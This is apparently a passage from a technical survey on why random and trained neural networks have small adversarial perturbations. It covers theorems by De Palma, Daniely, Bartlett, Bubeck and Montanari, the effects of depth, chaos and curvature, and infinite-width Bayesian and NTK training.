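The theorem's constants are far from tight, as De Palma and colleagues acknowledge. At d = 3,072 with M = 1, it guarantees an ℓ1 distance of at least 0.0039‖x‖ with probability one half. The median in the linear baseline is about 0.18‖x‖, nearly fifty times larger. The theorem is therefore much more useful for predicting how the distance depends on d than for estimating its size.

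The proof starts by fixing the output at x, say at a positive value. The output at a nearby point is then a known mean, close to that value, plus a random fluctuation, and it can reach zero only where the fluctuation cancels the mean. Dudley's theorem bounds the expected maximum of the fluctuation over the ball, using the number of small balls needed to cover it. The Borell–TIS inequality shows that the actual maximum is unlikely to exceed the expected one by much. A boundary can therefore cross the ball only if the output at x is small or the fluctuation is unusually large. The expected maximum is proportional to r, and a Gaussian variable falls within a small distance of zero with probability proportional to that distance. The bound on the probability of a nearby boundary is therefore roughly proportional to r, as the probability itself is in the linear baseline.

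De Palma and colleagues used the ℓ1 norm because relatively few Euclidean balls cover an ℓ1 ball, so the expected maximum grows only logarithmically with d. Bounds for the other norms follow from the ℓ1 bound. For example, a perturbation of Euclidean length r has an ℓ1 norm of at most √d·r, so the guaranteed distance in ℓ2 is smaller than the one in ℓ1 by a factor of √d. If the entries of x are of order one, the distance relative to the norm of x is at least of order 1/√d in every norm, up to logarithms.

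ReLU networks satisfy the second condition because the ReLU correlation map never lowers the correlation between two inputs, so no layer enlarges their relative difference. The weight variance scales outputs and differences by the same factor, so it cancels. Biases raise the output variance without enlarging differences. The bound is therefore the same for every choice of weight and bias variance.

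The guarantee depends on the architecture only through M, the square root of the ratio of input positions to positions left before the final fully connected part. M is 1 for a fully connected network and for a convolutional network that keeps every position. A network that pools a 32 by 32 image down to 8 by 8 has M = 4, which makes the guarantee four times weaker, although the true distance need not be shorter.

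De Palma and colleagues tested the scaling on random networks of several architectures, including one with three residual blocks. For each image size they drew 200 networks and attacked each at 10 images of random pixels, using three or four attack algorithms per norm and keeping the shortest successful perturbation. The median relative distance fell as 1/√d in the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, with close agreement from about d = 100 upwards. Attacks give only upper bounds on the distance, so these experiments cannot directly confirm the lower bound. They do show that perturbations of the predicted order are enough to change the classification at ordinary widths, including in a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. De Palma and colleagues also attacked trained networks, where the theorem no longer applies.

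### Moving in a fixed direction

The second half of the theorem concerns a direction v chosen before the weights are drawn. The probability that the label changes anywhere between x and x + rv is at most p if

r ≤ πp‖x‖ / (2M + π)

In a fully connected network M is 1, and for p = 1/2 the right-hand side is 0.305‖x‖. So with probability at least one half, the input can move by 30% of its length in a fixed direction without its label changing. This distance does not depend on d, whereas the distance to the nearest adversarial example shrinks as d grows.

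The proof uses Rice's formula, which gives the expected number of zeros of a Gaussian process along a line in terms of how quickly its correlation changes. This expected number is an upper bound on the probability of at least one zero.

For an infinitely wide ReLU network without biases, Rice's formula gives the exact expected number of label changes along a straight segment, which is the angle the segment covers as seen from the origin, divided by π. This holds at any depth because the correlation map has slope 1 at c = 1, so each layer preserves very small angles to leading order. Moving at right angles to the input x by 30.5% of its length covers 17 degrees, so the expected number is 0.094. The probability of a label change is then at most 9.4%, well below the 50% that the general theorem allows.

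### Why one gradient step is enough

De Palma and colleagues take the matching upper bound from earlier work on high-dimensional geometry. If inputs are spread evenly over a sphere and each class fills a sizeable part of it, most inputs lie close to the boundary of any classifier. In *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Schacham (2020) object that this result depends on how the inputs are distributed and covers only cases in which no classifier could be robust. Humans recognise images without being fooled by adversarial examples, so the cases in which a robust classifier exists are more interesting. Daniely and Schacham therefore fixed an arbitrary nonzero input and drew only the weights at random, and most of the later theorems use the same setting.

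If the input is scaled so that ‖x‖ = √d, a relative distance of 1/√d corresponds to a length of 1. Most of these proofs have three steps. The first shows that |f(x)| is at most a constant with high probability. The second shows that the gradient at x has length at least a constant. The third shows that the gradient barely changes within a ball around x whose radius is larger than the ratio of the first constant to the second.

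Given these three facts, an attacker can compute the gradient once at x and follow it in a straight line, because its direction barely changes along the way. Bubeck and colleagues prove that the step η∇f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖² changes the output by η, with an error of at most |η| times the largest relative change of the gradient within a ball of the step's length. If the gradient changes by at most 10% in that ball and the attacker chooses η = −1.2f(x), the output moves towards zero by at least 1.08|f(x)|, which is enough to flip its sign.

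The first two steps follow from standard estimates for sums of many independent terms. The third is harder because it has to hold at every point of the ball at once, including points an attacker chooses after seeing the weights. Bubeck and colleagues cover the ball with a fine grid, bound the change of the gradient at each grid point and add up the probabilities of failure. ReLU makes this harder because the gradient jumps whenever a neuron switches on or off, but in a wide layer each neuron contributes little to the gradient, so a few switches do not matter.

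Bubeck and colleagues also note that their proof for ReLU works with a direction that does not depend on the input. This direction is the sum of the first-layer weight vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's output weight. In a wide two-layer network, it makes an angle of about 45 degrees with the gradient at any given input, so a step along it must be about 1.4 times as long as a step along the gradient. An attacker could thus flip the classification of most images by adding or subtracting a multiple of a single pattern. Researchers have found such universal perturbations in trained networks too.

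### Which networks the theorems cover

Daniely and Schacham proved the first of these results, for ReLU networks of fixed depth in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. Their attack uses gradient flow, which moves the input continuously along the gradient at its current position. They only had to show that the gradient stays long, even if it changes along the way. Switching off a ReLU neuron deletes a column from the next weight matrix. A random matrix that maps into a much smaller space can lose many of its columns and still reach every direction in that space, and a short move of the input switches off only a few of the strongly active neurons. The gradient's length therefore stays above a fixed bound, and the flow changes the sign of the output after a distance of order √(ln d).

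Daniely and Schacham chose the Euclidean norm deliberately. Shamir and colleagues had already proved that changing a few pixels can flip a ReLU network's output, but without limiting the size of the changes. Daniely and Schacham give the example of a linear classifier with weights of at most 1/√d in size, pixel values between −1 and 1, and an output of at least 1. To flip that output, an attacker who may alter only a fixed number of pixels has to change at least one by an amount of order √d, which takes it far outside the permitted range.

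The requirement that layers shrink excludes the wide networks that mean-field theory studies. Bubeck and colleagues removed it for two-layer networks. For smooth activation functions, their theorem allows any sufficiently large width N that grows more slowly than exponentially in d. For ReLU, N has to exceed d by a factor of order log² d and stay below about exp(d^0.24), so widths near N = d are not covered. They also replaced gradient flow with a single gradient step.

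Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) extended the one-step attack to any fixed depth in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*. Layers may become narrower or wider, provided that none is exponentially wider than another. They write the change in the gradient as a sum with one term per layer, each containing the neurons that switch on or off in that layer. The narrowest layer up to a given point is decisive because it limits how many dimensions a ball of inputs can occupy from there on, which limits the size of the grid.

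These results are asymptotic, and the proof by Bartlett and colleagues applies only to networks far wider than any real one. It requires the width of the narrowest layer to exceed a power of the logarithm of the width of the widest, where the exponent is 240 times the number of hidden layers. Their bound on the length of the perturbation also contains a constant that grows exponentially with depth. The evidence that the 1/√d law holds at practical sizes comes from experiments such as those of De Palma and colleagues.

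The upper limit on width left open the possibility that exponentially wide networks are safer. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) ruled this out for fixed depth. The result holds for widths that grow at any rate and for the Gaussian process itself. The activation function must be continuous and not constant, with a derivative that exists almost everywhere, is continuous almost everywhere and grows no faster than a polynomial. Both ReLU and tanh qualify. The networks have no biases.

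Montanari and Wu controlled the function only along the gradient direction, instead of controlling the gradient throughout a ball. This is difficult because the direction depends on the same weights as the function, but it depends on them only through a few combinations, such as the first layer's totals at x. Holding these combinations fixed and redrawing the rest of the weight matrix independently gives the joint distribution of the outputs before and after the step.

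For two layers this yields an explicit limit. If the weight variance is 1 and ‖x‖ = √d, the typical relative distance is

(|Z|/√d) · √(E[φ(z)²] / E[φ′(z)²])

where Z and z are standard Gaussian variables. For ReLU both expectations are ½, so the result is the same as for the linear baseline. A step of 2/√d, or 3.6% of the input's length at d = 3,072, flips about 95% of such networks. For tanh the square root is 0.92, and the distances are 8% shorter.

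*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) uses a geometric argument instead of gradients. If the first layer's weights have no preferred direction, rotating them at random is equivalent to rotating the input at random. With an odd activation function such as tanh and no biases, f(−x) = −f(x), so the set of rotated inputs with a positive output is as large as the set with a negative one. In high dimension d, any set that fills half of a sphere comes within a relative distance of order 1/√d of almost every point on the sphere. A randomly rotated input is therefore almost always close to an input with the opposite label.

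This argument assumes nothing about the later layers except that they have odd activation functions, no biases and weights independent of the first layer's. It holds at any depth and width and gives usable constants. For a fully connected network with d = 3,072, an adversarial example lies within 12% of the input's length with probability at least one half. This bound is ten times the median distance in the linear baseline, but it is guaranteed for a finite network. Unlike the gradient proofs, the argument does not give a method for finding the example.

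Daniely also covers convolutional ReLU networks of fixed depth and any width, but his bound for them depends on the number of channels, which is the number of values the input has at each position. In the worst case, the relative distance is of order one over the square root of the number of channels. An ordinary colour image has three channels, so the bound exceeds the length of the input and gives no information.

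Daniely and Mehalel (2026) showed in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that convolutional networks also have adversarial examples at a distance of order ‖x‖/√d, where d counts all values of the input, and that a single gradient step finds one with probability at least 0.95. Convolution is harder to analyze because it reuses a few random weights at every position, so the full matrix has far fewer independent entries than its size suggests. Daniely and Mehalel used a Fourier decomposition to split the matrix into small blocks that act separately, then bounded the singular values of each block with standard random-matrix methods.

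Their theorem assumes a fixed depth and a width that does not grow too much from one layer to the next. It covers smooth versions of ReLU but not ReLU itself. It also excludes tanh, because the activation function's slopes at u and −u must never both approach zero. The number of channels, including input channels, must be at least on the order of the logarithm of the number of positions. It is therefore unclear whether the theorem applies to photographs, which have three channels regardless of size.

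### Weight scale and depth in ReLU networks

None of the ReLU theorems distinguishes between order and chaos. As the previous section showed, changing the weight variance of a ReLU network without biases only rescales its output. Two such networks with χ1 = 0.5 and χ1 = 2 can have identical decision boundaries, so the weight variance does not help predict the adversarial distance. Daniely and Schacham, and Bartlett and colleagues, both point out that their results do not depend on the weight variance.

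This argument fails when the network has biases, because larger weights change the input's contribution relative to that of the biases. The true distance can therefore depend on the variances, although the guarantee of De Palma and colleagues still does not.

A ReLU network without biases is linear around almost every input, so f(x) = ∇f(x)·x. Bartlett and colleagues show that the direction of this gradient is uniformly random, whatever its length. The ratio |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖ is therefore |u·x| for a random unit vector u, which has exactly the same distribution as in the linear baseline, at any depth and width. In a narrow, deep network the gradient may be much shorter than in an infinitely wide one, but the output shrinks with it.

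Depth does affect whether the gradient stays constant over that distance. If a perturbation turns x by a small angle θ, a fraction θ/π of the neurons in the first hidden layer switch on or off, and the fraction is slightly smaller in later layers. At infinite width, the correlation between the gradients at the two inputs is approximately

(1 − θ/π)^(L−1)

At d = 3,072, a perturbation of relative length 1/√d rotates the input by about 0.018 radians and switches 0.6% of the neurons in each layer. The correlation is 0.90 with 20 layers and falls to about 0.37 with 175. A single gradient step should therefore work well when the depth L is much smaller than π√d. This is a rough guide, because the calculation assumes a perturbation chosen without knowledge of the weights.

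Bartlett and colleagues proved that sufficiently deep ReLU networks have no adversarial examples, because they give every input the same label. If the depth is at least d³ and the width is large enough, then with probability at least 0.9 the relative difference between the outputs at any two inputs of equal length is at most of order √(ln d/d). For a small colour image, d³ is 29 billion layers, and Bartlett and colleagues leave open how sensitivity changes between fixed depth and depth d³.

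Random networks start to favour a single label much earlier. In a Gaussian process, two inputs whose outputs have correlation c receive different labels with probability arccos(c)/π. For two orthogonal inputs, this probability is 50% in a linear network. With the ReLU correlations given above, it falls to about 16% after ten layers and 10% after twenty.

A boundary can nevertheless remain close. By Rice's formula, the expected number of label changes along the quarter circle between the two orthogonal inputs is one half at every depth. With twenty layers, only 10% of networks give the two ends different labels, so many of the changes must come in pairs, the second reversing the first. Montanari and Wu say that random functions become rougher with depth. They expect that adversarial examples will still exist in deep networks as long as each label covers a substantial share of the inputs, but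 that a single gradient step will be less likely to find them.

### What chaos and order add in tanh networks

In a tanh network, the size of the output levels off with depth while the gradient can keep growing, so the rescaling argument does not apply.

To estimate the effect, take a network without biases in the chaotic phase and an input for which the first layer's totals already have the settled squared length q*. The output then has standard deviation √q*, and the gradient has mean squared length σ_w² χ1^(L−1). The input's own length is √(d q*)/σ_w. Dividing the typical output by the typical gradient, and then by the input's length, gives

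relative distance ≈ (|Z|/√d) · χ1^(−(L−1)/2)

The distance to the nearest adversarial example is the linear baseline multiplied by a factor that depends on the phase, roughly χ1^(−L/2) in a deep network. With χ1 = 1.2 and 20 layers, the distance is about six times smaller, and the median at d = 3,072 falls from 1.2% of the input's length to about 0.2%. At the edge of chaos, depth has no effect to this order.

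The formula is a first-order calculation, not a theorem. For two layers, it agrees with the limit that Montanari and Wu proved. For greater fixed depths, their theorem confirms the order 1/√d but not how the constant depends on χ1. The lower bound of De Palma and colleagues also supports the formula. In a tanh network, their constant M would be about χ1^((L−1)/2) for inputs of settled length, and the guaranteed distance would shrink by the same factor. The calculation assumes that the network is nearly linear over the perturbation, which is consistent with its result, because a random perturbation of the predicted length would still be only about 1/√d of the signal's size after growing through all the layers.

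Chaos shrinks the typical distance to the boundary by the same factor for random and adversarial perturbations. Along a fixed direction, that distance falls from about the length of the input to about 18% of it in the example above. An adversarial perturbation therefore remains about √d times more effective than a random one.

The estimate also assumes a wide network, because it uses the mean squared gradient. In the previous section's tanh example, with 96 layers of 64 neurons at the edge of chaos, the median squared gradient was only 8% of its infinite-width value. The typical adversarial distance would then be about 3.5 times the estimate, and it would vary widely between networks.

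In the ordered phase, with biases present, the same formula gives distances that grow with depth. At χ1 = 0.8 and 20 layers, they are about eight times the baseline. The biases lengthen them further, by a factor of √(q*/(q* − σ_b²)) for an input of settled length. The formula stops being meaningful once the distance reaches the length of the input. Ignoring the bias factor, that happens at a depth of about ξ_c ln d, where ξ_c is the correlation depth scale, or about 36 layers for d = 3,072 and χ1 = 0.8. At that depth, the outputs for different inputs are almost identical, and nearly all inputs receive the same label.

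This kind of robustness has little value for a classifier. Schoenholz and colleagues found that networks stop being trainable at a depth of about 6ξ_c. At that depth the formula gives distances about 20 times the baseline (a median of 24% of the input's length at d = 3,072), but only because the network barely distinguishes between inputs.

Without biases, the ordered phase offers no such protection. When σ_w² is below 1, every signal shrinks towards zero, where tanh is nearly linear, so the network behaves like a linear classifier. The output and its gradient shrink together, and their ratio stays at the linear baseline. Since f(−x) = −f(x), opposite inputs still receive opposite labels at any depth. The long distances in the ordered phase therefore come from the biases, which add nearly the same amount to the output for every input.

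## Curvature of the function in input space

The distance estimate for tanh networks assumed that the output is nearly linear between an input and its closest adversarial example. Chaotic networks are known for computing highly curved functions, and this curvature may make them fragile. But researchers use "curvature" to mean three different things.

The network maps a curve of inputs, such as a circle, to a curve in N-dimensional space at each layer. The curvature of this image curve at a point is 1/R, where R is the radius of the circle that fits it most closely there. The decision boundary is a surface in input space, and its curvature measures how quickly the direction perpendicular to it turns along the surface. The Hessian of the output f, the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the input, describes the output's curvature by measuring how quickly the gradient changes. Boundary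 curvature and output curvature are related but different. For example, f and f + f³ have the same decision boundary, but their second derivatives differ away from it.

### Curves of inputs

Poole and colleagues followed a circle of inputs through a random tanh network whose signals have settled at the length q*. Let g_l be the mean squared speed per neuron at which the image in layer l moves as the input goes round the circle, and let k_l be the curvature of the image multiplied by √N. In a wide network,

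g_l = χ1 g_(l−1)

k_l² = 3χ2/χ1² + k_(l−1)²/χ1

χ2 = σ_w² E[φ″(√q* z)²]

starting from g_1 = q* and k_1² = 1/q*. The coefficient χ2 is the stretch factor χ1 with the activation function's second derivative in place of its slope. Stretching a curve makes it less curved, just as a larger circle bends more gently, and this accounts for the division by χ1 in the last term of the recursion. The other term is new bending, which the activation function adds in every layer. It is proportional to the square of the speed, and the 3 is the fourth moment of a standard Gaussian.

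In the chaotic phase the two effects balance, and k_l² settles at 3χ2/(χ1(χ1 − 1)). The curve keeps getting longer while its curvature stays constant, so it has to make more and more turns. Let T_l = k_l√g_l be the total angle through which the curve's direction turns, counted in full turns. The original circle has T_1 = 1, and the two recursions combine into

T_l² = T_(l−1)² + 3(χ2/χ1) g_(l−1)

In the ordered phase, g_l shrinks exponentially, so the total turning stays bounded at any depth. The total turning grows like √l at the edge of chaos and exponentially in the chaotic phase.

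Most of the simulations used 1,000 neurons per layer, σ_w = 4 and σ_b = 0.3, for which χ1 is about 2.4. According to the recursion, the curve becomes about 74 times longer over ten layers and makes about 350 full turns. The measured lengths and curvatures agreed closely with the predictions. Poole and colleagues explain that the ever tighter bends that appear in two-dimensional plots of such curves are an artefact of projecting a high-dimensional curve onto a plane.

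The width N does not appear in the recursion, so only depth produces exponential growth. Poole and colleagues also proved that in networks with one hidden layer and a bounded activation function, the length of the image divided by √N can grow no faster than √N, whatever the weights. They then used linear regression to fit sine waves of various frequencies from the outputs of random networks. Deeper networks captured higher frequencies, but widening a network with one hidden layer to 10,000 neurons did not help at high frequencies.

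These results do not apply directly to ReLU, whose second derivative is zero except at the kink, where it is infinite. A ReLU network maps a straight line of inputs to a series of connected straight segments.

### The decision boundary

A linear classifier on the last layer has a flat decision boundary in that layer's space, but the inputs that map to this boundary form a curved surface in input space. If the input has d dimensions, this surface has d − 1 principal curvatures at each point, one for each of a set of perpendicular directions along it. They are the eigenvalues of the Hessian of the classifier's output with respect to the input, after the Hessian is restricted to directions along the surface and divided by the length of the gradient.

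Poole and colleagues had no formula for the principal curvatures of the decision boundary, so they measured them. They started from random inputs, moved each one until the output was zero, and computed the derivatives at that point. The four largest curvatures, which are positive, and the four smallest, which are negative, all grew exponentially in magnitude with the number of layers between the input and the classifier.

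### Bending scale and adversarial distance

The one-step attacks in the previous section work because the gradient is almost constant over the adversarial distance. Whether this also holds in a deep chaotic network depends on how far the input can move before the function curves appreciably.

The curve recursion gives this distance for tanh networks. Take the setting of the earlier estimate, with no biases and an input x of settled length, and move at right angles to x in a direction chosen without knowledge of the weights. The typical slope of the output is

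√q* · χ1^((L−1)/2) / ‖x‖

and its typical second derivative is

k_L q* · χ1^(L−1) / ‖x‖²

Dividing the slope by the second derivative gives the bending scale, the distance over which the slope changes by about its own size:

bending scale ≈ ‖x‖ χ1^(−(L−1)/2) / (k_L√q*)

The typical adversarial distance was ‖x‖ χ1^(−(L−1)/2) / √d. Both contain the same power of χ1, so it cancels from the ratio:

bending scale / adversarial distance ≈ √d / (k_L√q*)

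For the earlier example with χ1 = 1.2 and 20 layers, k_L√q* is about 3.3. At d = 3,072, the bending scale is 5.4% of the input's length and the typical adversarial distance is 0.32%, 17 times shorter. The gradient changes by only a few percent before the attacker reaches the boundary. At the edge of chaos, k_L√q* grows like √L, so the ratio of the bending scale to the adversarial distance is of order √(d/L), which is still large at ordinary depths.

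The factor √d arises because the output is about √d times steeper along the gradient than along a random direction. Along a random line, the output fluctuates irregularly, and the distance to a zero is about the same as the distance over which the output bends. If an attacker follows the gradient instead, the output crosses zero long before it bends much.

An attacker could also look for the direction in which the function curves most. In the infinite-width limit, the Hessian resembles a symmetric matrix of independent Gaussian entries, whose largest eigenvalue is about 2√d times the typical size of an entry. The gradient's length is also about √d times the typical size of its entries, so the bending scale keeps the same order of magnitude even in the worst direction. This requires a width well above d, and in narrower networks the function may bend much faster along a few directions.

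In a chaotic network, depth makes the decision boundary more curved and brings it closer to the inputs, both at the rate χ1^(L/2). Both changes happen because small differences grow with depth. The curvature itself contributes almost nothing to the attack, and the linear baseline has adversarial examples even though its boundary has no curvature.

### Penalising curvature in trained networks

Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained networks stay as close to linear as random ones. Measurements by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, suggest that ordinarily trained networks do not. They attacked an 18-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10, changing each pixel value by at most 4 on a scale from 0 to 255. A single gradient step left 38% of the images correctly classified, while 20 smaller steps left 0.2%. If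 the network had been linear over this range, one step would have lowered accuracy as much as twenty. But almost every image had an adversarial example within the range, often presumably much closer than the limit, so the network may be closer to linear over the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

After a few further epochs of training on adversarial examples, accuracy under the same two attacks was 61% and 57%. The loss also became much less curved as a function of the input. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the curvature by comparing gradients at inputs a small but finite distance apart, because the exact second derivatives of a ReLU network's outputs are zero almost everywhere.

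They also derived a bound that shows when curvature should matter. Let c be the increase in the loss needed to change the decision, G the length of the loss gradient and ν the largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian. If the loss is locally quadratic, the adversarial distance is at least

(G/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/G²) − 1)

When νc/G² is small, the bound is close to c/G and curvature has little effect. When the ratio is large, the bound is close to √(2c/ν) and curvature dominates. For the output of a random tanh network, this ratio is of order 1/√d.

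Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested whether lower curvature causes robustness by training networks with a curvature penalty and no adversarial examples. The penalty is the squared change in the loss gradient over a short step along the signs of the gradient's entries. With pixel changes of up to 8, the 18-layer network kept 36% accuracy under a 20-step attack, compared with 44% for adversarial training and 0% for ordinary training. Accuracy on unperturbed images fell from 95% to 81%. On a wider network, an attack that does not use gradients was no more successful than one that does, so the penalty probably did not merely hide the gradient from the attacker. They concluded that adversarial training succeeds because it reduces curvature, and that making a network more linear makes it more robust, contrary to the older view that excessive linearity causes adversarial examples.

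The weak point in this argument is that they penalised the curvature of the loss, which is different from the curvature of f. With two classes, let p be the probability that the network assigns to the wrong one. The usual logarithmic loss then has gradient −p∇f and Hessian

p(1 − p) ∇f ∇fᵀ − p∇²f

The first term is present even if f is linear. It grows with the square of the gradient of f and points along that gradient. A penalty on loss curvature is therefore partly a penalty on gradient size, especially when it is applied along the gradient's signs. One of their measurements is consistent with this: the cosine between the loss gradient and the most curved direction rose from 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning to 0.90 afterwards, and it would be 1 for a linear f.

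### Curvature or gradient size

In *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022) separated the two effects. They defined normalised curvature as the largest stretching factor of the loss Hessian divided by the length of the loss gradient, so multiplying the loss by a constant leaves it unchanged. Its inverse is a bending scale for the most curved direction. They lowered normalised curvature by using a smooth version of ReLU whose sharpness the network learns under a penalty, and by limiting how much the other layers can stretch their inputs. They compared this method with several others on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, using an 18-layer residual network. The last two columns give accuracy under attacks with ℓ2 norms of 0.1 and 0.2.

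| Training | Gradient norm | Normalised curvature | Accuracy at 0.1 | Accuracy at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.7 | 271 | 37.6% | 16.1% |
| Low-curvature network | 22.0 | 70 | 39.7% | 17.7% |
| Smooth activation and weight decay | 18.1 | 70 | 38.0% | 16.2% |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 89 | 61.1% | 38.1% |
| Curvature penalty of 2018 | 8.9 | 116 | 61.3% | 39.0% |
| Low-curvature network and gradient penalty | 9.9 | 25 | 63.4% | 42.7% |
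| Adversarial training | 8.0 | 64 | 64.7% | 45.0% |

All seven networks had between 76% and 78% accuracy on unperturbed images. Two had about a quarter of the standard network's curvature but gradients of similar size, and they were hardly more robust. The 2018 curvature penalty produced the same gradient norm as a direct gradient penalty and almost the same robustness, although it left the curvature higher. In this comparison, gradient size accounts for most of the gain in robustness.

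Curvature makes a difference once the gradient is small. Adding the low-curvature design to the gradient penalty raised accuracy by 0.8 percentage points at a perturbation of 0.05, by 2.3 at 0.1 and by 4.6 at 0.2. The gain grew with the size of the perturbation, as an effect of second derivatives should. The figures are averages over only two runs, and stronger attacks could lower all of them.

The measured curvatures are also very different from those of random networks. A normalised curvature of 271 means a bending scale of about 0.004, far shorter than the perturbation of 0.1 that halves the standard network's accuracy. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the measurements are of the loss instead of f, in the most curved direction, and for an activation function with an almost ReLU-like kink. But if this local curvature determined fragility, cutting it to a quarter should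 have improved robustness much more than it did.

On a larger scale, Wang (2024) reported in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* that a gradient penalty alone gave 52% accuracy under attack on ImageNet, compared with 56% for state-of-the-art adversarial training, while using 60% of the computation. The penalty worked only with smooth activation functions, probably because it controls the gradient at the training images and smoothness keeps the gradient small between them.

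A flat loss can also be misleading. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, multiplied the last layer's weights in trained image classifiers by factors of up to 50. This makes the network more confident without changing any decision, so every adversarial distance stays the same. But the loss around the original images became much flatter, staying almost constant along the path of an attack before rising abruptly. They measured flatness with respect to the weights, but their measure depends on confidence in the same way as the factor p(1 − p) above. Along the path of a stronger attack, the sharpness peaked at the decision boundary and then fell almost to zero, where the network misclassified the images with high confidence.

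Evidence is mixed on whether activation functions with lower curvature make networks more robust. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) argued from a two-layer calculation that a larger second derivative of the activation function makes the output more curved and the network less robust. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) varied the peak second derivative over a wide range in adversarially trained networks and found that robustness was highest when the peak was between 4 and 10. On CIFAR-10, their best activation function reached 54.8% accuracy under a standard set of strong attacks, compared with 51.4% for ReLU, which has an infinitely sharp kink, and 48.1% for Swish, a smooth function with a peak of 0.5. Networks whose peak was too low also fitted unperturbed images less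 well, so part of their lower score reflects lost accuracy rather than greater fragility. Each setting had a single training run.

Adversarial training also straightens curves of inputs. *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* (2026) reports that paths of images were less curved at the output of an adversarially trained 50-layer residual network than at its input. Training the same network to tolerate shifted images reduced curvature only slightly. In AlexNet, a smaller and older network, adversarial training did not reduce it much either. Adversarial training also shrinks gradients, so these results do not show that straighter paths make a network robust.

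Low curvature has a more direct effect on the stability of the gradient. In the tests of Srinivas and colleagues, random noise changed the gradients of low-curvature networks about ten times less than those of standard ones. Stable gradients matter to people who use them to explain which pixels influenced a decision, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) studies curvature for this purpose. It estimates that explicit curvature penalties require about four times the computation of standard training. Poschl (2025), in *The Curvature Rate λ*, instead measured how fast successive derivatives of a network grow. On two small tasks, a penalty based on this rate gave flatter functions and better-calibrated confidence at similar accuracy.

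Stable gradients also make attacks easier to find. A strongly curved network can resist a single gradient step and still fail against several, as with the 38% and 0.2% above. The same problem can undermine adversarial training that uses only one step per image to save time. *SORA* (2026) reports that the loss surface becomes highly distorted when such training breaks down. The network then appears robust to the one-step attack it trained on, but multi-step attacks succeed.

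## Training in the infinite-width limit

At infinite width, two kinds of training give an explicit formula for the trained network's prediction. In Bayesian inference, the random network defines a prior distribution over functions, and the training data narrow it to functions that fit. In gradient descent, each weight moves so little that the network behaves like a linear model with a fixed kernel. Differentiating either formula with respect to the input shows how sensitive the prediction is to changes in the input.

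### Two formulas for the trained network

Let X be the n training inputs x_1, …, x_n, and let y be the vector of their labels, each +1 or −1. K(X, X) is the n by n matrix of kernel values between training inputs, and K(x, X) is the row of kernel values between a new input x and the training inputs.

In principle, one could do Bayesian inference by drawing an enormous number of random networks and keeping those that match the labels. A Gaussian process makes this unnecessary. Its values at x and at the training inputs are jointly Gaussian, and fixing some entries of a Gaussian vector leaves the others Gaussian. If the labels contain noise of variance τ², the output at x has mean and variance

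m(x) = K(x, X) [K(X, X) + τ²I]⁻¹ y

v(x) = K(x, x) − K(x, X) [K(X, X) + τ²I]⁻¹ K(X, x)

This new distribution is the posterior. Its mean is the usual prediction, and its variance measures the remaining uncertainty. The variance depends on the training inputs but not on their labels.

For gradient descent, collect all the weights and biases in one vector w. A training step on x_i moves w along the gradient ∇_w f(x_i), which changes the output at x in proportion to the neural tangent kernel (NTK):

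Θ(x, x′) = ∇_w f(x) · ∇_w f(x′)

In an ordinary network, this kernel changes as the weights move. Jacot and colleagues proved in 2018 that, with suitable scaling, it stays constant in the infinite-width limit. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, give the resulting prediction for squared loss and a small learning rate η. After training time t, the output averaged over random initial weights is

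f_t(x) = Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ [I − exp(−ηtΘ(X, X))] y

As t grows, the exponential vanishes, and the formula becomes the Bayesian mean without noise, with Θ in place of K.

A single network also keeps part of the random function f_0 that it computed before training. At the end of training, this remainder is

f_0(x) − Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ f_0(X)

It is zero at the training inputs but generally not elsewhere.

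### Posterior samples and real labels

De Palma and colleagues argued that their guarantee for random networks extends to Bayesian training if the true labels come from a function drawn from the same random network. For any particular set of labels, a function g sampled from the posterior differs in distribution from an untrained network. But averaging over all the labels the random target could produce removes the conditioning, because Σ p(y) p(g | y) = p(g). On average, g therefore has the same adversarial distances as an untrained network.

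Real labels do not fit the premise that the target function is drawn from the random-network prior. Such a function changes sign at a relative distance of about 1/√d from a typical input, so the correct label would change there too. A perturbation of this size does not change the content of a photograph. Real labels are therefore very unusual draws from the prior, and an average over all draws is a poor guide to the posterior they produce. The argument also concerns one function sampled from the posterior, whereas a Bayesian prediction normally uses the posterior mean.

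De Palma and colleagues found that the adversarial distance in trained networks had the same order of magnitude as before training. On MNIST, it was close to its value before training. On CIFAR-10, it was shorter by a factor of about three, which they attribute to differences between the two datasets.

Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Guarantees for Bayesian Inference with Gaussian Processes*, avoided the premise by working with the posterior for the actual labels. They take one input x and a set T of permitted perturbed inputs, and bound the probability that a function drawn from the posterior falls by more than δ somewhere in T:

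P(f(x) − f(x′) > δ for some x′ in T) ≤ exp(−a²/(2s²))

Here s² is the largest posterior variance of f(x) − f(x′) over T, and a is δ minus both the largest fall in the posterior mean and Dudley's bound on the expected maximum of the random fluctuation. The result applies when a is positive. The proof uses Dudley's theorem and the Borell–TIS inequality, as does the later proof by De Palma and colleagues.

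Checking points one at a time would not give such a guarantee. In an example from Cardelli and colleagues, ten independent points are each safe with probability 0.85, but the probability that all ten are safe is only about 0.2.

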